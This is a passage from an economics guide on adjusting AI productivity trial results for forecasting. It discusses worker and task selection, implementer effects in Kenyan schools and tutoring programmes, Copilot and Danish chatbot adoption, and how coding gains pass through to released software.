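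Strictly, the weights should be each group's share of output before workers started using the tool, and headcount is an approximation. Novices produce less, so a 30 percent gain for them adds less to the total. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, new agents resolved about 1.8 issues an hour and those with eight to ten months' experience about 2.5. At those rates, novices who make up 15 percent of the industry's staff do only 11 percent of its work, so the estimated industry-wide gain falls from 8.75 to 7.8 percent. For time saved, the weights should be shares of working time.

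A forecaster can reweight only by traits that the study recorded. Allcott's reweighted forecast matched the later households on every recorded trait that affected savings but was still 0.41 points too high. Splitting a trial into groups also makes each estimate less precise. The estimates of 39 percent for Microsoft's newer developers and 13 percent for its longer-serving ones are too uncertain to establish the ratio between them.

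Reweighting also treats experience as fixed, but a tool can change how fast people learn. Support agents who had the assistant from their first day were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months and more than 3 after five months. Agents without it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. If staff who learn with a tool stay ahead, the future gain among experienced workers could exceed any gain measured among people who learned the job without it.

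### One chosen task and a week of ordinary work

The choice of task can matter even more than the choice of worker. The best-known figure for AI and programming, the 55.8 percent cut in time with Copilot, comes from a single exercise. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork in May and June 2022 and gave 45 of them access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a small web server in JavaScript, labelled a "toy" in the instructions because it only had to turn one piece of text into another and did not need to handle real network traffic. Participants could see the twelve tests their code had to pass, and they earned between $20 and $160, with higher pay for finishing faster.

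Seventy of the 95 participants finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161. The 95 percent confidence interval for the time saving runs from 21 to 89 percent, so the saving is very uncertain even among these people.

Most programming is unlike this exercise, which started from scratch, had a complete written description and used a popular language. Peng and colleagues chose a standard task to measure time precisely, and they warned that benefits might vary across tasks and languages. But they also noted that computer and mathematical workers earn about 2 percent of US GDP, and that a 55.8 percent productivity increase for all of them would have a notable effect on growth.

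Cui and colleagues instead counted whatever pull requests developers completed in their normal jobs. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes their result as roughly half of the earlier one, but this compares 55.8 percent less time with 26 percent more output. On a common scale the gap is wider:

| | Time per task | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen exercise | 56% less | 126% more |
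| Ordinary work at three firms | 21% less | 26% more |

The second row assumes that developers worked the same hours as before. On that assumption, the gain in ordinary work was 0.37 times the gain in the exercise when measured as time saved, and 0.21 times when measured as output.

Both results could be correct. If Copilot saved 56 percent of the time on a quarter of developers' work and 10 percent on the rest, the average saving would be about 21 percent. These shares are invented, but the example shows how an accurate result for one kind of task can far overstate the saving across a whole job.

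Task choice is only one possible reason for the gap. The participants also differed, and developers spend part of their week on things other than coding, so time saved on code may not all turn into more code. A forecaster who uses the 0.21 factor has therefore already allowed for some of the loss between faster work and finished output. It is usually better to start from Cui and colleagues' 26 percent and leave the factor out.

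Peng and colleagues saw signs that developers who spend more hours a day coding gain more from AI. Paradis and colleagues saw signs of the same pattern in their trial at Google, where the difference was large but not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, trials that recruit full-time coders will overstate the gain for the many people who write code only occasionally.

### Tasks beyond the model's ability

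AI makes people's work worse on some tasks. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. One set of tasks suited the model. The researchers designed another task that GPT-4 would fail, a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes.

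*Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary by Business Data Solutions, reports that on the suitable tasks, consultants with GPT-4 worked 25 percent faster, completed 12 percent more of them and produced better work. On the business case, 84.5 percent of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0 and 70.6 percent in the two groups that had it. One of those two groups had also received an overview of how to write prompts.

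The researchers chose one set of tasks within the model's abilities and one beyond them, so neither result is an average for consulting. To use the results, a forecaster needs to estimate how much real work falls into each group. Suppose a tenth of tasks are beyond the model, users cannot tell which ones, and the share of wrong answers on them rises by 19 percentage points. If each wrong answer means doing the task again, the extra work takes about 2 percent of working time (0.10 × 0.19). That is small next to a 25 percent gain in speed, but a wrong answer that reaches a client can do far more harm than the loss of the hours needed to redo the task.

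The mix of tasks matters less in some jobs. The support assistant shortened chats by about 10 percent for the most common problems, 14 percent for moderately rare ones and 11 percent for the rarest. Reweighting those results for another company's mix of questions would barely change the average.

All these experiments tested old tools, though their publication dates can hide this. The BCG paper came out in a journal in March 2026, but *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, recounts that the study first appeared in September 2023, when generative AI had been publicly available for less than a year. A current model may well solve the case that GPT-4 got wrong. Every model still does some tasks badly, but a forecaster needs recent evidence to know which ones.

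### When the trial understates the gain

Early sites can also gain less than average. Allcott notes that an organisation willing to test new ideas may already run several similar programmes, leaving less for another one to add. A software company whose staff already use three AI tools will gain less from a fourth than a firm with none would gain from its first.

A trial may also concentrate on the hardest cases. If an employer tests a tool on its most senior staff, reweighting raises the estimate. In the earlier example, a pilot in which 15 percent of workers were novices would have shown an 8.75 percent gain. Reweighting to a workforce with 40 percent novices would raise the estimate to 15 percent, an adjustment factor of 1.7.

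METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, was a hard case for AI because the developers already knew their own projects extremely well. A newcomer to the same code might have gained from the same tools. The usual discount for unrepresentative volunteers lowers the estimated gain, so applying it to a trial like this would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

In other cases no correction is necessary. Before the main rollout, the customer-support company ran a randomized pilot with about 50 agents, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar effects in both. The check is imperfect because they had no data on the pilot's control group and had to use all other agents without the tool as the comparison. But when an employer extends the same tool to more people in the same job, as this one did, a correction factor close to 1 is a fair assumption.

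### What to ask of a study

A few facts about a trial settle most of these adjustments, and its authors can usually supply them even if the paper doesn't.

- How many organisations did the researchers approach, and how many agreed? In an evaluation of American job training in the 1980s, officials approached 200 centres and 16 took part. If nearly everyone agreed, the factor for firms can stay close to 1.
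- Who picked the workers? Managers may choose their strongest people or those with time to spare, and volunteers may be enthusiasts. Output before the trial, for those with and without the tool, will often show it.
- What was the gain for each level of experience, and how many people were in each group? Reweighting is impossible without both.
- Did the tasks come from a normal week's work, or did someone select them? For selected tasks, a forecaster needs to know what share of the job they represent and should assume a smaller gain on the rest until there is evidence for it.
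- Could the tool have moved work to another person, place or month without adding any? An outcome for the whole department over a longer period is safer than one for the people with the tool.
- Which model did people use, and when?

Choosing sites better would improve the estimates more than any of these corrections. Allcott tested this by drawing sites at random from the 111 and comparing their average with the average of the sites that went first. A fairly small random sample predicted the overall result well, while the average of the early volunteers stayed too high until nearly all the sites were included. Statistical adjustment for the suppliers' characteristics was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and no AI tool has been tested at nearly that many. An AI company with hundreds of business customers could draw twenty of them at random and focus on persuading the reluctant ones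 to take part.

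## Adjusting for how well the tool is introduced outside the trial

A trial usually has people whose job is to make it work. They explain the tool, notice when participants stop using it and fix what breaks. When other firms adopt the tool, their managers have to do all this on top of their normal work. The gain can therefore depend on the implementer (the people or organisation introducing the tool or programme), even if the workers and tasks match those in the trial. Isolating this effect requires two implementers to deliver the same programme to similar groups, which rarely happens but did in Kenya's primary schools.

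### Contract teachers in Kenya

In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would pay for schools to hire extra teachers on short contracts. Trials in Kenya and India had found that such teachers raised test scores cheaply. They earned far less than civil servants, and a school could in principle replace one who did badly. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the government could get the same results as a non-governmental organisation (NGO).

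The researchers randomly assigned 192 government schools across all eight provinces to three groups of 64. Each school in the first group was to get a contract teacher through the Ministry of Education, and each school in the second was to get one through the local branch of the charity World Vision. The third group was to get none. Both implementers offered the same contracts and required the same teaching certificate. The trial ran from June 2010 to October 2011, and the same team tested pupils in maths and English at all the schools.

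| Gain over schools with no contract teacher | World Vision | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for scores before the trial | 0.18 SD | 0.02 SD |
| Unadjusted | 0.15 SD | 0.12 SD |

Bold and colleagues prefer the figures adjusted for earlier test scores, which put the government's gain at about a ninth of World Vision's. Without the adjustment, it is about four fifths. The government's schools happened to have higher scores before the teachers arrived, so similar scores at the end meant less progress. Adjusting for such a difference is standard, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had tampered with the random assignment. But the adjusted gap of 0.16 SD has a standard error of about 0.10, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.35. The trial shows that a programme may lose nearly all its effect under a different implementer, but the estimate is too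 imprecise to supply an adjustment factor for other programmes.

Differences between the teachers do not seem to explain the gap. Those hired through the government were more likely to have post-secondary education, and none of the recorded traits was associated with the size of the gains. Two thirds of the government hires were friends or relatives of existing teachers or school committee members, compared with 37 percent of World Vision's, but this was not associated with smaller gains either.

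Management differed more. The government paid its teachers about three months late on average and World Vision about two, and one extra month of delay would account for a third of the gap in scores. Monitors visited 96 percent of World Vision's schools, compared with 85 percent of the government's. World Vision's schools also had a contract teacher for 13.0 of the 17 months, compared with 11.6 in the government's schools.

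Politics seems to have mattered most, and it became a problem because the programme was growing. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union sued and organised a strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to give all 18,000 permanent civil-service jobs. The agreement did not cover the teachers in the trial. Even so, 38 percent of those hired through the government believed the union had represented their interests, compared with 15 percent of those hired through World Vision. Teachers who expect a permanent job have less reason to worry about their contract running out. The gap in scores was roughly half as large where the government's teachers had no recorded contact with the union or with any of the 18,000. This is only a correlation, because contact with the union was not randomly assigned.

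The government did get good results in some schools. Four of its schools combined higher pay, central hiring and training for the parents' committee that oversaw the teacher, and their pupils scored 0.53 SD above those in schools with no contract teacher. Another four had the same pay and hiring but no training, and their pupils scored 0.25 SD below the same comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. The exact numbers are unreliable because each group had only four schools. The training was slow and expensive, and the national programme left it out. An employer that buys AI licences for everyone but drops the pilot's workshops makes a similar cut.

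The same pattern appears in other countries. Eva Vivalt, in *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020), compared many kinds of development programmes and found smaller effects when governments ran them than when academics or NGOs did, even after allowing for the size of each study. In the nudge trials, by contrast, having academics on the team made no difference. An organisation can send a reminder letter with little effort, but it has to pay and supervise a teacher every month. Who runs a programme probably matters most when the programme depends on continued effort.

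### Tutoring in larger programmes

Tutoring needs a lot of that effort, and there are enough trials to see how its effects change as programmes grow. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, pooled 265 randomized trials from the United States and other rich countries. The *Review of Educational Research* published the study in June 2026. The working paper of October 2024 gives these averages:

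| Students offered tutoring | Average gain in test scores |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 SD |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 SD |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 SD |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 SD |

Most of the evidence on tutoring comes from programmes much smaller than the ones policymakers have in mind. In 59 percent of the studies, fewer than 100 students were due to get tutoring. Yet about three quarters of American public school students live in districts large enough to need a programme for 1,000 or more.

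The average effect across all the trials was 0.42 SD. Among American programmes evaluated with standardized tests, it was 0.21 SD for those with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more, which is between a third and a half of the overall average. The last estimate is imprecise because only nine studies covered programmes that large.

Studies of even larger programmes, which did not assign students at random, mostly found smaller gains. Across eight American districts that tutored more than 12,000 students in 2022–23, the gains were 0.03 SD in maths and 0.07 SD in reading, neither statistically significant. Nashville's schools hired their own teachers as tutors and got students to attend often, but the students gained only 0.09 SD in reading and nothing in maths.

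Kraft and colleagues considered four explanations for the decline, including that it partly reflects how studies are designed and published. Most of their tests found little evidence of missing null results, but effects averaged 0.45 SD in peer-reviewed journals and 0.22 SD in other reports. Small programmes may also select pupils with similar scores, which inflates their effect sizes.

Another explanation is that organisers change the design as a programme grows. Programmes with more than 1,000 students planned an average of 27 hours of tutoring, compared with 39 hours for those with 100 to 399, and large programmes were less likely to offer one-to-one tutoring. Adjusting for recorded differences between the programmes and studies removed about 30 percent of the decline. Education Week (2025) reports that research supports tutoring in very small groups at least three times a week, for about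 50 hours over a semester, and that schools often find this hard to reproduce. Money is one obstacle. The Hechinger Report notes that this kind of tutoring has sometimes cost more than $4,000 a year per student.

Larger programmes may also reach pupils who gain less. The share of pupils still learning English was 13 percentage points higher in the smaller programmes, and the share in special education was 11 points higher. Some earlier studies found that tutoring helps struggling and disadvantaged pupils most.

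The last explanation is that delivery gets worse. Few of the trials measured delivery, so the evidence comes mainly from districts that expanded tutoring after the pandemic. These districts struggled to find staff and get students to attend, and they reached fewer students, for less time, than planned.

Only part of the fall to between a third and a half therefore belongs in this step, because a forecaster who has corrected for selective publication and the mix of participants has already accounted for some of it. The part that belongs here comes from the changes in design and the decline in delivery, and nobody has measured how much of the fall they cause together.

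Effects shrank less with size in tutoring programmes that shared certain features. These programmes taught in person during the school day, used a ready-made curriculum, had no more than three students per tutor, and held at least three sessions a week and 15 hours in total. Among programmes with all these features, the average effect was 18 percent smaller in those for 100 to 399 students than in those for fewer than 100, compared with 42 percent smaller across all programmes. In programmes for 400 to 999 students, it was 44 percent smaller with all the features and 54 percent smaller overall. Only one programme with more than 1,000 students had all the features, so there is no good evidence on whether they still help at that size.

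### Does software avoid the problem?

An AI tool avoids one cause of these losses. A district that expands tutoring has to hire more tutors, who may be less able than the first ones, but a software company gives every customer the same model. It can also correct a fault for all of them at once, and a labour dispute will not make the model's answers worse.

But the Kenyan government also used a copy. Its contracts had the same terms as World Vision's and its teachers were about as well qualified, yet the results seem to have depended on how the government paid and supervised the teachers and on what they expected from it. With an AI tool, the employees who use it respond to how their organisation behaves. Their employer may buy licences without showing anyone what the tool does well, or may forbid its use with customer records, where it might save the most time. Workers who think the tool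 threatens their jobs may avoid it. That fear is probably stronger when a company announces a tool for everyone than when 50 volunteers try it.

The product can differ between firms too. The customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied drew on the company's own past chats, so a firm with poor records could install the same software and get worse suggestions. Many Danish employers have their own chatbots, mostly versions of ChatGPT adapted with internal data, their own prompts and extra security. The quality of the chatbot that staff get depends partly on how well their employer adapts it.

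Pilot results for AI tools need a smaller discount than those for tutoring, because software can be copied, while expanding a tutoring program requires finding thousands of good tutors. The size of the discount otherwise depends on how employers introduce the tool and how much workers use it. Two large studies of ordinary office work show that both can vary widely.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot at 66 firms

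In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs (not GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant). Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers, half of whom were randomly chosen to get a licence for six months. Some firms probably offered training, but none required people to use the tool for particular tasks. The researchers, three of whom worked for Microsoft and one of whom did not, used the software's activity records instead of asking people how much time they had saved.

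Workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 hours less on email each week, or about 11 percent. For people whose licence led them to use Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. The larger figure assumes that the licence saved no time for anyone who used Copilot less often, so it is too high if occasional users also saved some time. A forecast for firms that hand out licences and leave the rest to their staff should start from 1.3 hours.

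All 66 firms had volunteered for the experiment and had the same product, yet use varied widely between them. Licence holders used Copilot in 41 percent of weeks on average, but the figure was 6 percent at one firm and 75 percent at another. If the time saved is proportional to use, each worker would save about 0.2 hours a week at the first firm and 2.4 hours at the second.

A worker's firm explained 26 percent of the variation in use. Workers' earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 12 percent, and their industry less than 5 percent. Dillon and colleagues suggest that training and management may account for much of the difference between firms, but they had no data on either.

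Weekly use of Copilot also fell, from 55 percent of licence holders in the peak week, soon after the licences arrived, to about 37 percent in a typical week of the last two months. A two-week pilot would have measured only the early, higher use. In this case the drop did not wipe out the email saving, which appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the study.

Copilot did not change the time people spent in meetings, even though they used it there more than anywhere else. An earlier report on the experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covered 56 firms and found that meeting time rose significantly in as many firms as it fell. People can change their email habits on their own, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. The typical participant had only one close colleague with a licence, because Microsoft was limiting each firm to 300 licences.

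A company-wide introduction might therefore save more time than this trial did. The experiment offers little support for that idea, since the effects were not significantly different for workers who had more colleagues with licences. But this was a weak test, because even in that group only 37 percent of close colleagues had a licence on average.

### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied chatbots of all kinds, mainly ChatGPT, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers, at the end of 2023 and again at the end of 2024. Each survey drew about 25,000 replies from 7,000 workplaces, which they linked to official records of pay and hours.

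Users in Humlum and Vestergaard's study said that chatbots saved them 2.8 percent of their working hours on average, whereas trials in some of the same occupations often found gains above 15 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard say the results differ mainly because the trials concentrated on occupations where chatbots help most and because many employers provide less support than an experiment does. The adjustment for how well the tool is introduced should include only the difference in support.

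Workers used chatbots much more when their employer encouraged it:

| | Employer does not encourage use | Employer encourages use |
|---|---|---|
| Has used a chatbot for work | 47% | 83% |
| Uses one every day | 8% | 21% |

Encouragement was also associated with 10 to 40 percent greater reported benefits, including time savings, better quality and more creativity.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the updated version of the study, compares chatbot use by what employers provided. Where employers offered no encouragement, company chatbot or training, about 40 percent of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers offered all three, 93 percent had used one, 28 percent used one daily, and 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day.

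Employers chose these policies themselves, so better managers or keener staff could explain the better results. The researchers compared workers in the same occupation and checked whether the firm's age, size and productivity, or the worker's mix of tasks, could explain the difference, and the pattern held. Another bias probably works in the opposite direction, because encouragement brings in people who would not otherwise have used a chatbot. They may gain less than the enthusiasts, which would lower the average benefit per user.

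The study is better known for its findings on pay. The 2025 version found no effect on earnings or hours up to June 2024 and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. The 2026 version extends the records to December 2024 and rules out effects larger than 2 percent, which replaces the earlier 1 percent limit. The study found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily.

This result is consistent with a large gain in productivity. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated in 2025 that only 3 to 7 percent of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. At that rate, even a 20 percent gain in productivity would raise pay by no more than 1.4 percent, too little for the 2026 analysis to rule out. The reported time saving is a better guide to productivity, although people tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them.

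Company accounts avoid that problem. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* that adopting AI raised labour productivity at European firms by 4 percent on average, and by more at firms that also invested in training. The estimate covers AI in general, including older kinds of data analysis, so it does not measure the effect of chatbots alone. A forecaster cannot find the loss from poor delivery by dividing the 4 percent by the gain in a trial, because a firm's output also depends on how many of its tasks suit AI and on what its staff do with the time they save.

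### Choosing an adjustment factor

The Danish survey allows a rough estimate of the loss per user. If encouragement makes the benefits 10 to 40 percent greater, users without it get between 0.71 and 0.91 of what encouraged users get (1 ÷ 1.4 and 1 ÷ 1.1). About 43 percent of the Danish workers had an employer that encouraged chatbots in late 2024. These workers were more likely to use one, so they made up more than 43 percent of users:

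encouraged share of users = (0.43 × 83) ÷ (0.43 × 83 + 0.57 × 47) = 0.57

Suppose a trial took place at a firm that encouraged its staff to use the tool. Applying its result to all users would need a factor between

0.57 + (0.43 × 0.71) = 0.88

and

0.57 + (0.43 × 0.91) = 0.96

This loss is much smaller than the one in Kenya, but it could be an underestimate, because many trials give people more help than simple encouragement and the Danish benefits are self-reported. For a well-supported trial of an AI tool, multiplying the gain per user by 0.7 to 1 seems sensible, though the 0.7 is a judgement.

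The range leaves out people who do not use the tool at all. They cause a bigger loss, which the forecast includes later through the adoption share, the fraction of suitable work actually done with AI. The size of that later adjustment depends on how the trial reported its result. The saving of 1.3 hours at the 66 firms is an average that already includes licence holders who ignored the tool, so a forecaster should multiply it only by the share of workers who will get a licence.

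The factor can stay close to 1 if the same employer keeps up the training and support as it extends the tool. It should exceed 1 if the trial had worse support than the firms in the forecast will have. For example, if the trial firm switched on a chatbot without explaining how to use it, and the forecast covers firms that will train their staff, the Danish figures suggest raising the gain per user by 10 to 40 percent.

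### What to look up

Training is the easiest thing to check. A forecaster needs to know how many hours of training participants received, who taught them and whether the budget for wider use pays for the same training. Only about 30 percent of the Danish workers had taken any course on chatbots by late 2024, so a trial that began with a workshop for everyone gave more support than most workplaces did at the time.

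Published papers often leave out the support staff. Someone set up the accounts, connected the tool to the company's files and answered questions, and in a pilot that person may have worked for the supplier. If two engineers looked after 100 participants, the same support for 10,000 employees would take 200 engineers. If a company plans to have only five, the forecast should allow for its employees getting much less support than the participants did.

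Weekly activity records measure actual use much better than the number of licences sold. The best comparison is between use in the trial and use at ordinary customers of the same product, which the supplier can see even if it does not publish the figures. Without such records, the variation in use among the 66 firms, from 6 to 75 percent, is a reason to give a wide range. Those rates date from 2023 and 2024, when the tools were new to nearly everyone, so they should not be treated as current.

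Estimating persistence requires results from more than the first few weeks. The gain in the last month of a trial is usually a better starting point than the average over the whole trial, because it reflects both the people who gave up and the skill of those who carried on. A one-day trial, like many laboratory experiments, contains no information about persistence, so the forecaster has to estimate it from a longer study of a similar tool.

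## Converting time saved on a task into finished output

The corrections so far estimate how much time ordinary workers in ordinary firms would save on a task. The economy produces more only if that time leads to more finished goods or services, and some of it does not. Workers may spend it on something other than extra work, or their extra work may pile up waiting for someone to check, approve or sell it. Pass-through to output is the share of a gain on one task that appears as more finished products or services. The best measurements of it come from software, where public records cover every stage from the first line of code to the published program.

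### What people do with the saved time

When Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish chatbot users where their saved time went, 85 percent said they spent it on other tasks in their job. About 30 percent spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10 percent used it for more breaks or leisure. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some people reported several uses.

Moving saved time to another task does not guarantee more output. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Humlum asked, "Is the marginal task I'm shifting my work toward a productive task?" Some of these tasks exist only because of AI. Of the new AI-related tasks that the Danish workers described, 35 percent involved checking AI output or keeping AI use within the rules, and 26 percent involved fitting chatbots into the workplace. Ten percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported new work, mostly watching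 for and responding to students' use of AI. Schools may need this work, but it does not mean they teach more students.

Leisure may take up more of the saved time than the Danish survey suggests. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) estimates that AI let users spend an extra 1.3 percent of their working time on leisure at work, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. Workers benefit, but output statistics don't count this leisure. If these users saved about as much time as the Danish ones, who reported saving 2.8 percent of their hours, nearly half of the saving went into leisure. This comparison between two different surveys is loose, but the Danish figure of under 10 percent is a share of people, so it can't be used as the share of saved hours lost to leisure.

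Employers could also raise labour productivity by producing the same amount with fewer paid hours, but the Danish records show no such fall in hours up to the end of 2024.

Large savings are probably easier to use than small ones. Someone who saves ten minutes a day may have nothing useful to start in that time, while someone who saves a day a week can take on another project. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports from a survey of 38,375 American adults that 9 percent of workers save at least eight hours a week and account for more than half of all hours saved. These are the workers' own estimates, which tend to be too high. If the pattern is right, though, pass-through depends mainly on what a small group of people do with their time.

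### From lines of code to released software

The second loss occurs in the later stages of production. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this loss for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's internal data on who used its AI tools.

In a GitHub project, a developer writes lines of code in files and saves related changes together as a commit. One or more commits make up a pull request, which joins the project after review. Eventually the team packages the project as a release, a numbered version for people to use.

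The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which dates from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, which spread in early 2025, write and edit code across many files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, which followed a few months later, take a whole task and return a finished pull request. The table shows the average change 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted each tool.

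| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated |

Adding up each row gives the study's headline figures of about 180 percent more commits, 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. Comparing 180 with 30 slightly exaggerates how much of the gain is lost between commits and releases, because autonomous agents add commits but cannot publish releases themselves. Without agents, the gains are about 140 percent in commits and 30 percent in releases.

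The pass-through to releases depends heavily on the stage where a forecaster starts. Dividing the gain in releases by the gain at each earlier stage gives these ratios:

| Starting from the gain in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Commits | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Pull requests | 0.93 | 0.31 |

We can therefore learn almost nothing about finished software from a trial that counts lines of code. Cui and colleagues found a 26 percent gain in pull requests at three firms, which needs a smaller correction than a gain in commits would. The 0.93 is very uncertain because it is the ratio of two small, imprecise estimates.

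### How reliable are these figures?

Nobody assigned the tools at random, so Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study, which aligns developers by the week they adopted a tool and compares the change in their work with the change for similar developers who did not adopt it. People tend to try new tools when they are busy, which could make any tool look effective, so the researchers chose comparison developers who had been about as active as the adopters over the previous 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the matching date. They also took the comparison developers' work from exactly one year earlier, when fewer of them could have been using AI undetected.

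Adopters and comparison developers followed similar paths before adoption. The researchers also ran the same analysis on two products without AI, where it should find little effect. Commits rose by 14 percent after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, and by 23 percent after they began using Docker, a tool for packaging software. Both increases are far below the 109 percent for interactive agents, but a bias of 14 points would explain more than a third of the 36 percent for autocomplete. Still, the autocomplete estimate is not far from the 26 percent in Cui and colleagues' randomized trials.

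The figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, which gives people who write little code as much weight as people who write a lot. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55 percent, but together they make only 11 percent more commits. The least active quarter of developers gained 217 percent from interactive agents and the most active quarter gained 62 percent, so a forecast of total output should start closer to the lower figure.

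The release figures also have problems. They cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting the tool, which for Claude Code meant about 2,800 of 17,300 users. The gain varied by product, from 29 percent for Claude Code to almost nothing for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex. A team that publishes a new version every month may also keep to that schedule but put more into each version, which would not show up in a count of releases.

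### More apps, but no more use

The same study looked at whether the extra software reached anyone. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play had been falling for years, but recovered from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no increase.

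Total use did not rise with the number of apps. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals were flat or falling in the three stores where they could measure use. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

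The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to find and try apps than before. The data cannot separate these explanations. The study also had barely a year of data after interactive agents became common, so use may grow later. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that ratings and downloads are poor measures of what an app is worth to its users, and that they could judge quality only indirectly. They also had no data on the software that companies write for their own use or sell to other companies, which is a large part of the industry. The result is therefore strong evidence against a boom in consumer apps that people use, but much weaker evidence about software as a whole.

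### The weak-link model

Economists use the weak-link model to explain why a large gain at one stage can have a small effect on the final product. When each stage needs the others, the slow stages limit the whole. For two stages, the formula is

output multiple = [w × A^ρ + (1 − w)]^(1/ρ)

where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

A is how many times more the first stage produces than before. The weight w is roughly the percentage by which final output rises when the first stage produces 1 percent more. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more work from the first stage can make up for a lack of effort at the second. At 0 it cannot do so at all, and extra code is useless without extra review. (At exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and the output multiple is A^w.)

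As an illustration, suppose coding and reviewing have equal weights of 0.5 and the elasticity is 0.25. Coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, which matches a 180 percent rise in commits. Then ρ is −3, and

output multiple = [0.5 × 2.8^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.523^(−1/3) = 1.24

Output rises by about 24 percent. If coding became infinitely fast, the first term would disappear and output would be multiplied by 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, a 26 percent gain. Further improvements in coding speed could therefore add at most about 2 percentage points.

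The result depends on the elasticity, particularly for very large gains:

| Elasticity | Output gain, coding 2.8 times as fast | Output gain, coding infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 700% |
| 1 | 67% | no limit |

The elasticity hardly matters when gains are small. If coding became 15 percent faster, output would rise by 6.5 percent with an elasticity of 0.25 and by 7.2 percent with an elasticity of 1. Forecasters should therefore not apply the share lost in a study of very large gains to a modest gain.

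Demirer and colleagues chose the weight and elasticity that best fit the autocomplete results, rather than the equal weights used above. They applied the formula five times in a row, once for each step from lines of code to releases, and found a weight of 0.75 and an elasticity of 0.25. Starting from the 228 percent gain in lines of code, the formula then predicts gains of 54, 30, 19, 13 and 9 percent at the later stages. The measured gains were 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10 percent. The fit is good, but the researchers adjusted two numbers to match only five. They call the evidence suggestive and the model highly stylised.

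With those values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 percent. Interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, so they must have helped with more than writing code, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. Economists have applied the same model to tasks across the whole economy, which is a separate step in the forecast.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

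*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* examines the later stages of work at a single software company, which had set a public target of doubling output with AI. Among the 802 developers studied, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Comparing developers who used AI with colleagues in the same month gives a smaller factor of 1.46, and the data cannot show how much of the remaining increase AI caused.

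The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Pull requests that added features roughly doubled, and those that fixed bugs increased by a factor of 2.6, but the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code.

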